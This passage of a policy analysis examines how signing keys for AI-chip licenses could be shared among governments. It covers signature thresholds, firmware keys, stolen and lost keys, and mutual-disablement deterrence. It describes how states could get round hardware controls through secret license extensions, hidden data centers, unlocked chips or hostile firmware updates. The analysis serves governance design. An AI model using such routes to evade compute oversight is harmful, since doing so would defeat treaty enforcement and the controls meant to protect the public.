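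Suppose that *r* parties refuse to sign. The other *n* − *r* can still license the chip as long as there are at least *k* of them. Stopping the chip therefore takes

> *n* − *k* + 1

refusals. (Aarne and Petrie put the number of votes that can block a new rule at *n* − *k*, which is one too few. If a rule needs 10 votes out of 15, a state with five votes cannot block the other ten.)

In a hypothetical example, the United States, China and the European Union each hold one key, and each always signs license renewals for its own chips. India represents any country that has chips but no key.

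| Signatures needed (*k*) | Refusals that stop a chip | Who can stop China's chips | Who can stop India's chips |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | nobody else | all three together |
| 2 | 2 | the US and the EU together | any two |
| 3 | 1 | the US or the EU alone | any one |

If a license needs all three signatures, a single government can stop anybody's chips by refusing to sign. That would be the most careful rule for a license that permitted something dangerous, but it is the worst rule for every owner when the license just keeps ordinary chips running. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a majority or all of a set of governments could sign each license, to ensure international accountability. This would make governments accountable for granting licenses, but it would also make licenses easier to refuse.

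Aarne and Petrie point out that if one signature is enough to renew a license, the major states would have to agree unanimously before they could disable anyone's chips. A violator with a key would never agree to its own shutdown. China, the United States or the EU could therefore break the treaty and renew its own license, and India could break it if one key holder signed for it.

The number of signatures needed to keep a chip running and the number of refusals needed to stop it add up to *n* + 1, where *n* is the number of signers. With three signers, requiring more signatures makes it harder for a violator to keep its chips running but easier for a saboteur to stop someone else's. Adding signers can make both harder. Under a four-of-seven rule, a violator needs four signatures and a saboteur needs four refusals. However, the signers have to be independent. If four of the seven follow Washington's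 lead, the United States can license its own chips whatever it does with them and stop anyone else's.

A single international body could also hold the key. Ansari mentions Haydn Belfield's proposal for an International AI Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its members could vote on each refusal to renew a license, with the same thresholds as in a system of separate keys. But a chip can check only the signature, not the vote behind it. Keeping separate keys in different capitals is safer, because whoever physically controlled a single key could ignore the vote.

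### Keys in the owner's hands

An owner state is best protected from remote shutdown when it can renew its chips' licenses with its own key alone. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that need a license from the government of the place where they are meant to be used. A foreign government could not shut these chips down by refusing to sign, but it also could not use the licenses to enforce a treaty, because a government that wanted to break the treaty would keep signing for its own data centers.

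Local keys still help against thieves and smugglers. If a gang steals chips from a data center in Spain and sells them abroad, Spain can stop signing the chips' licenses, which will then run out wherever the chips are. This would also work against the smuggler who moved 2,400 chips from Malaysia to China if Malaysia's government wanted to stop the trade, but a government that profited from smuggling might keep signing.

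Each government's key should work only on chips sold to its own country. Suppose 20 governments hold keys, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of licensing smuggled chips through corruption or carelessness. If only Malaysia can license chips sold to Malaysia, someone who smuggles those chips has a 5 percent chance of getting licenses. If any of the 20 can license any chip, the chance is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64 percent.

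In Castro's example, a technology company in India buys 10,000 chips and might resell them to a Chinese firm. Local keys would remove much of the objection here, because they would let India cut off the reseller without letting the United States cut off India. If India did nothing, the United States could still end future sales.

A country that fears invasion could also use its own key for self-defense. If its government had to abandon its data centers, it could take the key abroad or destroy it, and the captured chips would stop working when their licenses ran out. The government would not have to rely on a foreign supplier to refuse to renew the licenses for the invader.

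A local key poses the greatest risk to the government's own citizens. Aarne and Petrie warn that it would give the government substantially more power over individual users. The government could quietly stop renewing the licenses of a newspaper or an opposition party.

### Any group that can enforce can also sabotage

More complicated rules are possible, such as "the owner state's signature, or those of any two others". A simple test for any of them is to list every group of signers whose refusal would stop a particular state's chips.

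If every group able to stop a state's chips includes the state itself, nobody can enforce a treaty against it. Enforcement therefore requires a group that can stop the chips without the state's consent. That group can also stop them when the state has complied, including during a war, because the chips can't detect whether the state has violated the treaty.

No arrangement of signatures avoids this. A design can change only who belongs to the group, how quickly the chips stop and how much computing the state loses. The speed depends on the license term and the reserve, and the loss depends on what the chips do when a license expires, for example whether they fall back on a baseline ruleset.

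A chip that checks the rules itself protects its owner only if nobody can tighten those rules. If the chip blocks any training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, no government has to decide whether the owner has cheated. But Aarne and Petrie warn that states with enough votes could write a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by one rival.

They also describe a "ratchet", under which rules can only become looser. The simplest version has no forced updates, so owners install only the updates that give them more freedom. A state could then buy chips knowing the strictest rules the chips would ever enforce. This would allow enforcement without enabling sabotage, but only for rules the parties can write in advance. Nobody could add a restriction when a new danger appeared or force owners to fix a flaw in the lock. A limit on the number of operations would also prevent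 less each year, as better methods achieved more with the same number.

Otherwise, the best hope is to choose signers who would act together against a violator but would not join an attack. Suppose the supplier and two neutral states hold the three keys for a country's chips. After a clear violation, the supplier refuses to sign, and each neutral state has a 90 percent chance of doing the same. If the supplier instead refuses in order to gain an advantage in a war, each neutral state has a 10 percent chance of refusing too.

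| Signatures needed (*k*) | Who must refuse | Chance of stopping a violator | Chance of a wartime shutdown |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | the supplier and both neutral states | 81% | 1% |
| 2 | the supplier and at least one neutral state | 99% | 19% |
| 3 | the supplier alone | 100% | 100% |

With these invented figures, requiring only one signature gives up about a fifth of the enforcement and removes nearly all of the danger. The real gain would probably be smaller. In the table, the neutral states decide independently, but a supplier that threatened one state's trade would probably threaten the other's too. If they always gave in together, the chance of a wartime shutdown in the first row would be 10 percent instead of 1. Neutral states might also hesitate to punish a violation if the evidence was disputed, as it usually would be.

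### The key behind the license key

Sharing the license keys achieves little if one company keeps the key that signs firmware. In Petrie's firmware design, whoever signs the firmware can replace the authorizer's public key. Suppose a license needs signatures from any two of the United States, China and the EU. The American government could order Nvidia to sign an update that replaces their three public keys with a single American one. Once an owner installed the update, the chip would reject any license without the American signature, even one signed by both China and the EU.

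A treaty would therefore need to put the firmware under shared control too. This is difficult on existing chips, because secure boot checks firmware against keys that the maker fused into the chip. The parties could split the maker's private key into shares, so that several of them had to cooperate to produce an ordinary signature, which the chips would accept without modification. But Nvidia would have held the whole key before the split, and nobody could prove that it had kept no copy. For future chips, the parties could create the key in shares from the start, so that no complete copy ever existed.

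Petrie's embedded design prevents anyone from replacing the license key, because the factory builds it into the circuits. But this also means no one can reliably transfer the authority to renew licenses later. Suppose an American regulator holds the private key when the chips are made, and five years later a treaty gives that authority to three governments. The chips will still accept only licenses signed with the original key. If the regulator gives each government a full copy, any one of them can sign alone. If it splits the key into shares, it may secretly keep a full copy. So the parties have to choose the signers before the design is final, perhaps years before they know what the treaty will contain.

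A supplier could still reassure a particular buyer by giving it a full copy of the key. The buyer could then sign its own license renewals, so the supplier could no longer stop those chips by refusing to sign. If each batch of chips had its own key, as Petrie suggests, the supplier could hand over the key for one country's chips and keep control of the rest. Handing it over would permanently end any enforcement against that country through those chips.

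A fixed license key also leaves the rest of the chip's firmware under the maker's control. The maker could disable the chip with a hostile update even if the owner had plenty of valid licenses.

Updates to a flexHEG can change who is allowed to sign later updates. If any two of three parties can approve every kind of update, two of them can remove the third from the list of signers. Petrie and Aarne propose different thresholds for different changes, such as a supermajority for a whole new system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within a fixed range. Changing the list of signers, or the number of signatures needed, should require everyone's signature, because otherwise a majority could rewrite the other safeguards.

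### Open designs with an owner's key

Some open-source security processors let the owner hold a firmware key. Petrie and colleagues say engineers could extend two of them, OpenTitan and Caliptra, into a guarantee processor. In OpenTitan, the chip's creator signs the lowest layer of firmware, and the owner's keys control the software above it. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started for data center chips, can require both the maker and the owner to sign its firmware.

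If the chip's owner alone signs the firmware layer that contains the license check, the owner can remove the check. If the maker and the owner must both sign, the owner cannot remove the check alone, and the maker cannot install a hostile update without the owner's agreement. Requiring both signatures suits a state that accepts licenses but distrusts future firmware.

A required second signature does not protect the owner against refusal to renew, however, or against new licenses that demand the latest firmware.

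A better division would put the license check in a small layer that nobody can change, and let the owner control the firmware above it. Reviewers from several states could examine that layer before production. Any mistake they missed would be permanent, and would probably help violators more than saboteurs, because violators would have years to look for it.

The makers of today's leading AI chips are still the only ones who sign the main firmware. Petrie and colleagues want companies to publish the designs of existing modules, such as Nvidia's GPU System Processor. This would help owners look for hidden triggers but wouldn't give them a signing key.

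### New rules and old ones

For flexHEGs that enforce an international ruleset, Aarne and Petrie propose a small group of "approvers", mostly major states or blocs. All of them must sign any new rules. The rules expire after a fixed period, such as three months, but a smaller number of approvers can extend them.

New rules and license extensions need different approval thresholds, because a veto over new rules lets a state protect itself from a hostile one, while a veto over extensions lets it stop everyone's chips.

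Requiring unanimity also lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can be, and a large group may take too long to agree while AI changes quickly. Small states might have to share one signature. Aarne and Petrie consider a supermajority vote as an alternative, with more votes for some states and perhaps a few for multinational companies. They expect major states to insist on a veto anyway, because the others could otherwise combine to outvote them.

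If any one of three approvers can extend the current rules, the chips lock down only if all three refuse. This protects well against sabotage, but it allows secret extensions. Suppose all three sign new rules that halve the largest permitted training run. One of them also secretly signs an extension of the old rules and uses it on 50,000 chips in a hidden data center. Those chips have a valid signature and cannot detect that newer rules exist. Inspectors who visit that state's other data centers will find the new rules in force.

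If extending a license takes signatures from two of three approvers, a cheater needs an accomplice. But two approvers can threaten to lock the third's chips unless it meets their demands. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage, for example to make a leading state share the benefits of AI.

They suggest two other defenses against secret extensions. Chips could report which version of the rules they run, with rollback protection to stop a return to the old version. This doesn't help with the hidden data center, whose owner can claim that the chips were lost in transit. Or each approver's private key could be kept inside a flexHEG processor that numbers or dates everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting versions. The details need further research, and the method works only if no other copy of the key exists.

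The hardest case is a state that has secretly learned to unlock its own chips. If every approver must sign an extension, that state can refuse and stop all chips except its own. If any one approver can extend the existing rules, the other states can keep their chips running, but they remain bound by those rules while the cheater ignores them. Loosening the rules requires the cheater's signature, so it could keep its rivals restricted until they had unlocked or replaced their chips. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of such a disadvantage could make these agreements unacceptable to many key states.

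If one approver cheats, an emergency clause could let the others lift the limits without its consent. But the chips can't check whether anyone has cheated, so two allies could use the same clause to free their own chips in secret. States that fear being trapped under the limits more than they fear such collusion might still want the clause.

### Stolen and lost keys

Under any of these arrangements, a thief who copies *k* keys can issue licenses, and if *n* − *k* + 1 keys are permanently lost, nobody can issue them. Suppose each key has a 5 percent chance of theft and a 5 percent chance of permanent loss during the chips' working life, independently of the others.

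| Rule | Thieves can issue licenses | Nobody can issue licenses |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 of 3 | 14% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Petrie suggests that two thirds of the regulators might have to sign each license, to limit the damage from a leaked key. In this example, a two-of-three rule makes both disasters about seven times less likely than a single key does, and a three-of-five rule makes them even less likely.

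Petrie recommends storing keys in hardware security modules, which are hardened devices that make signatures without revealing the private key. Signers should use modules from different makers, because if they all buy the same model, one flaw may expose all the keys. A quantum computer might also be able to work out private keys from public ones, so Petrie and Aarne prefer signatures designed to resist quantum computers. These signatures are especially important for keys that nobody can replace.

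A stolen firmware key is more dangerous to owners than stolen license keys, which only let more chips run. A thief with the firmware key can sign firmware that omits the license check or disables the chip, though an owner still has to install it. Petrie adds that someone could persuade an employee at the chip maker to plant a backdoor without stealing any keys.

Signing keys have leaked before. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, and criminals soon used them to pass off malware as Nvidia software. In 2023 a ransomware gang published private keys from the computer maker MSI. Some of the matching public keys were stored in fuses inside computers MSI had already sold, so MSI could not replace those keys.

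If chips in the United States also needed licenses, an enemy could attack the supplier state itself by destroying every copy of a single key, which would do the most harm to the country with the most chips. Backups make this harder, but each complete backup is another target for thieves. Splitting the key into five shares, any three of which can sign, protects against both destruction and theft. A supplier could also deliberately refuse to renew licenses and falsely blame a fire or a lost key. That excuse would be harder to believe if several governments held shares.

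### When each side can stop the other

Aarne and Petrie discuss an arrangement in which two rival blocs deliberately give each other the power to stop much of the other's AI computing by withholding licenses. Its purpose would be to let a bloc that was falling behind press the leader to slow down or share its technology. Aarne and Petrie don't expect the blocs to use this power regularly, and they compare the arrangement to a "less explosive" version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

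*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that major powers may soon deter one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, a form of deterrence it calls MAIM. It argues that states already have the means to make such threats, for example with cyberattacks, and suggests ways to make the deterrence stable.

A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Licenses would give both sides a non-nuclear way to carry it out. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also ask whether states could sabotage each other repeatedly. A cyberattack may work only until the victim repairs the flaw, but a government can keep refusing to sign renewals as long as the victim cannot bypass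 the locks.

Barnett and Scher point out that deterrence also needs clear limits that rivals can monitor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM assumes. Holding a key doesn't solve this, because FlexHEG records could show only what the reporting chips had done. A government that suspected a secret project would still have to decide whether to refuse licenses on incomplete evidence.

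Supporters answer that the danger of sabotage exists anyway. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, states would probably threaten any AI project that seemed to endanger their survival, and the right stabilizing measures could turn that impulse into deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that an unrestricted race also raises the risk of escalation, but expects deterrence to be temporary because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. In a license scheme, deterrence would fail once a state could train a decisive model on chips that needed no license.

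Whether mutual disablement stabilizes a crisis depends largely on what a state gains by being the first to refuse licenses. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on submarines. The power to refuse licenses survives more easily, because a state whose AI chips have all stopped can still withhold its signature from the attacker. Destroying the victim's keys beforehand would not help the attacker, which needs signatures from those keys to run its own chips.

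Suppose both sides have equal reserves and licenses that last *L* days. One side refuses to renew the other's licenses, and the victim does the same *d* days later. While licenses on both sides are expiring, the share of chips still working is *d*/*L* higher for the attacker than for the victim. Acting first therefore gains little when licenses are long. If the victim responds after one day, the attacker's lead is 14 percentage points with weekly licenses but only about 1 point with 90-day licenses.

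A state could gain much more by preparing in secret. If it has hoarded licenses, unlocked its chips or bought chips that need no license, it can be the first to refuse renewals and lose little. By Epoch AI's estimates, five American companies own the equivalent of about 14 million H100s, and China has about 2 million, perhaps half of them from Chinese makers. If all American-made chips needed licenses and Huawei's did not, a mutual shutdown would leave those companies with almost nothing and China with the equivalent of about a million H100s. The United States would have good reason to reject this scheme unless it covered Huawei's chips too.

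A countdown could also push a government into war. If its drones and air defenses relied on chips that would stop in two weeks, its generals would have a reason to attack before then, even if the refusal to renew the license was meant to deter an attack.

Aarne and Petrie also describe a narrower veto, which would be harder to build and would cover only new kinds of frontier training runs or a large expansion in the use of existing models. A related option is to separate research chips from those that run finished models, and apply the veto only to research chips. A baseline ruleset would prevent anyone from using the other chips for research. Armies and hospitals would keep their computing power if a renewal were refused, so the refusal would not give a country a deadline for going to war.

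The narrower veto is the more promising form of mutual disablement because it threatens the race for dominance that MAIM is meant to discourage and leaves most other computing alone. It could still reward moving first near the end of such a race. A state about to make a decisive advance would want to unlock its research chips, and a rival that suspected this would want to use its veto before the state succeeded.

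A country outside both blocs would have no key to retaliate with. It would be safest if its chips could run on a license from either bloc, since the two rivals would seldom agree to shut them down. But then either bloc could also protect the country when it broke the rules, by renewing its licenses.
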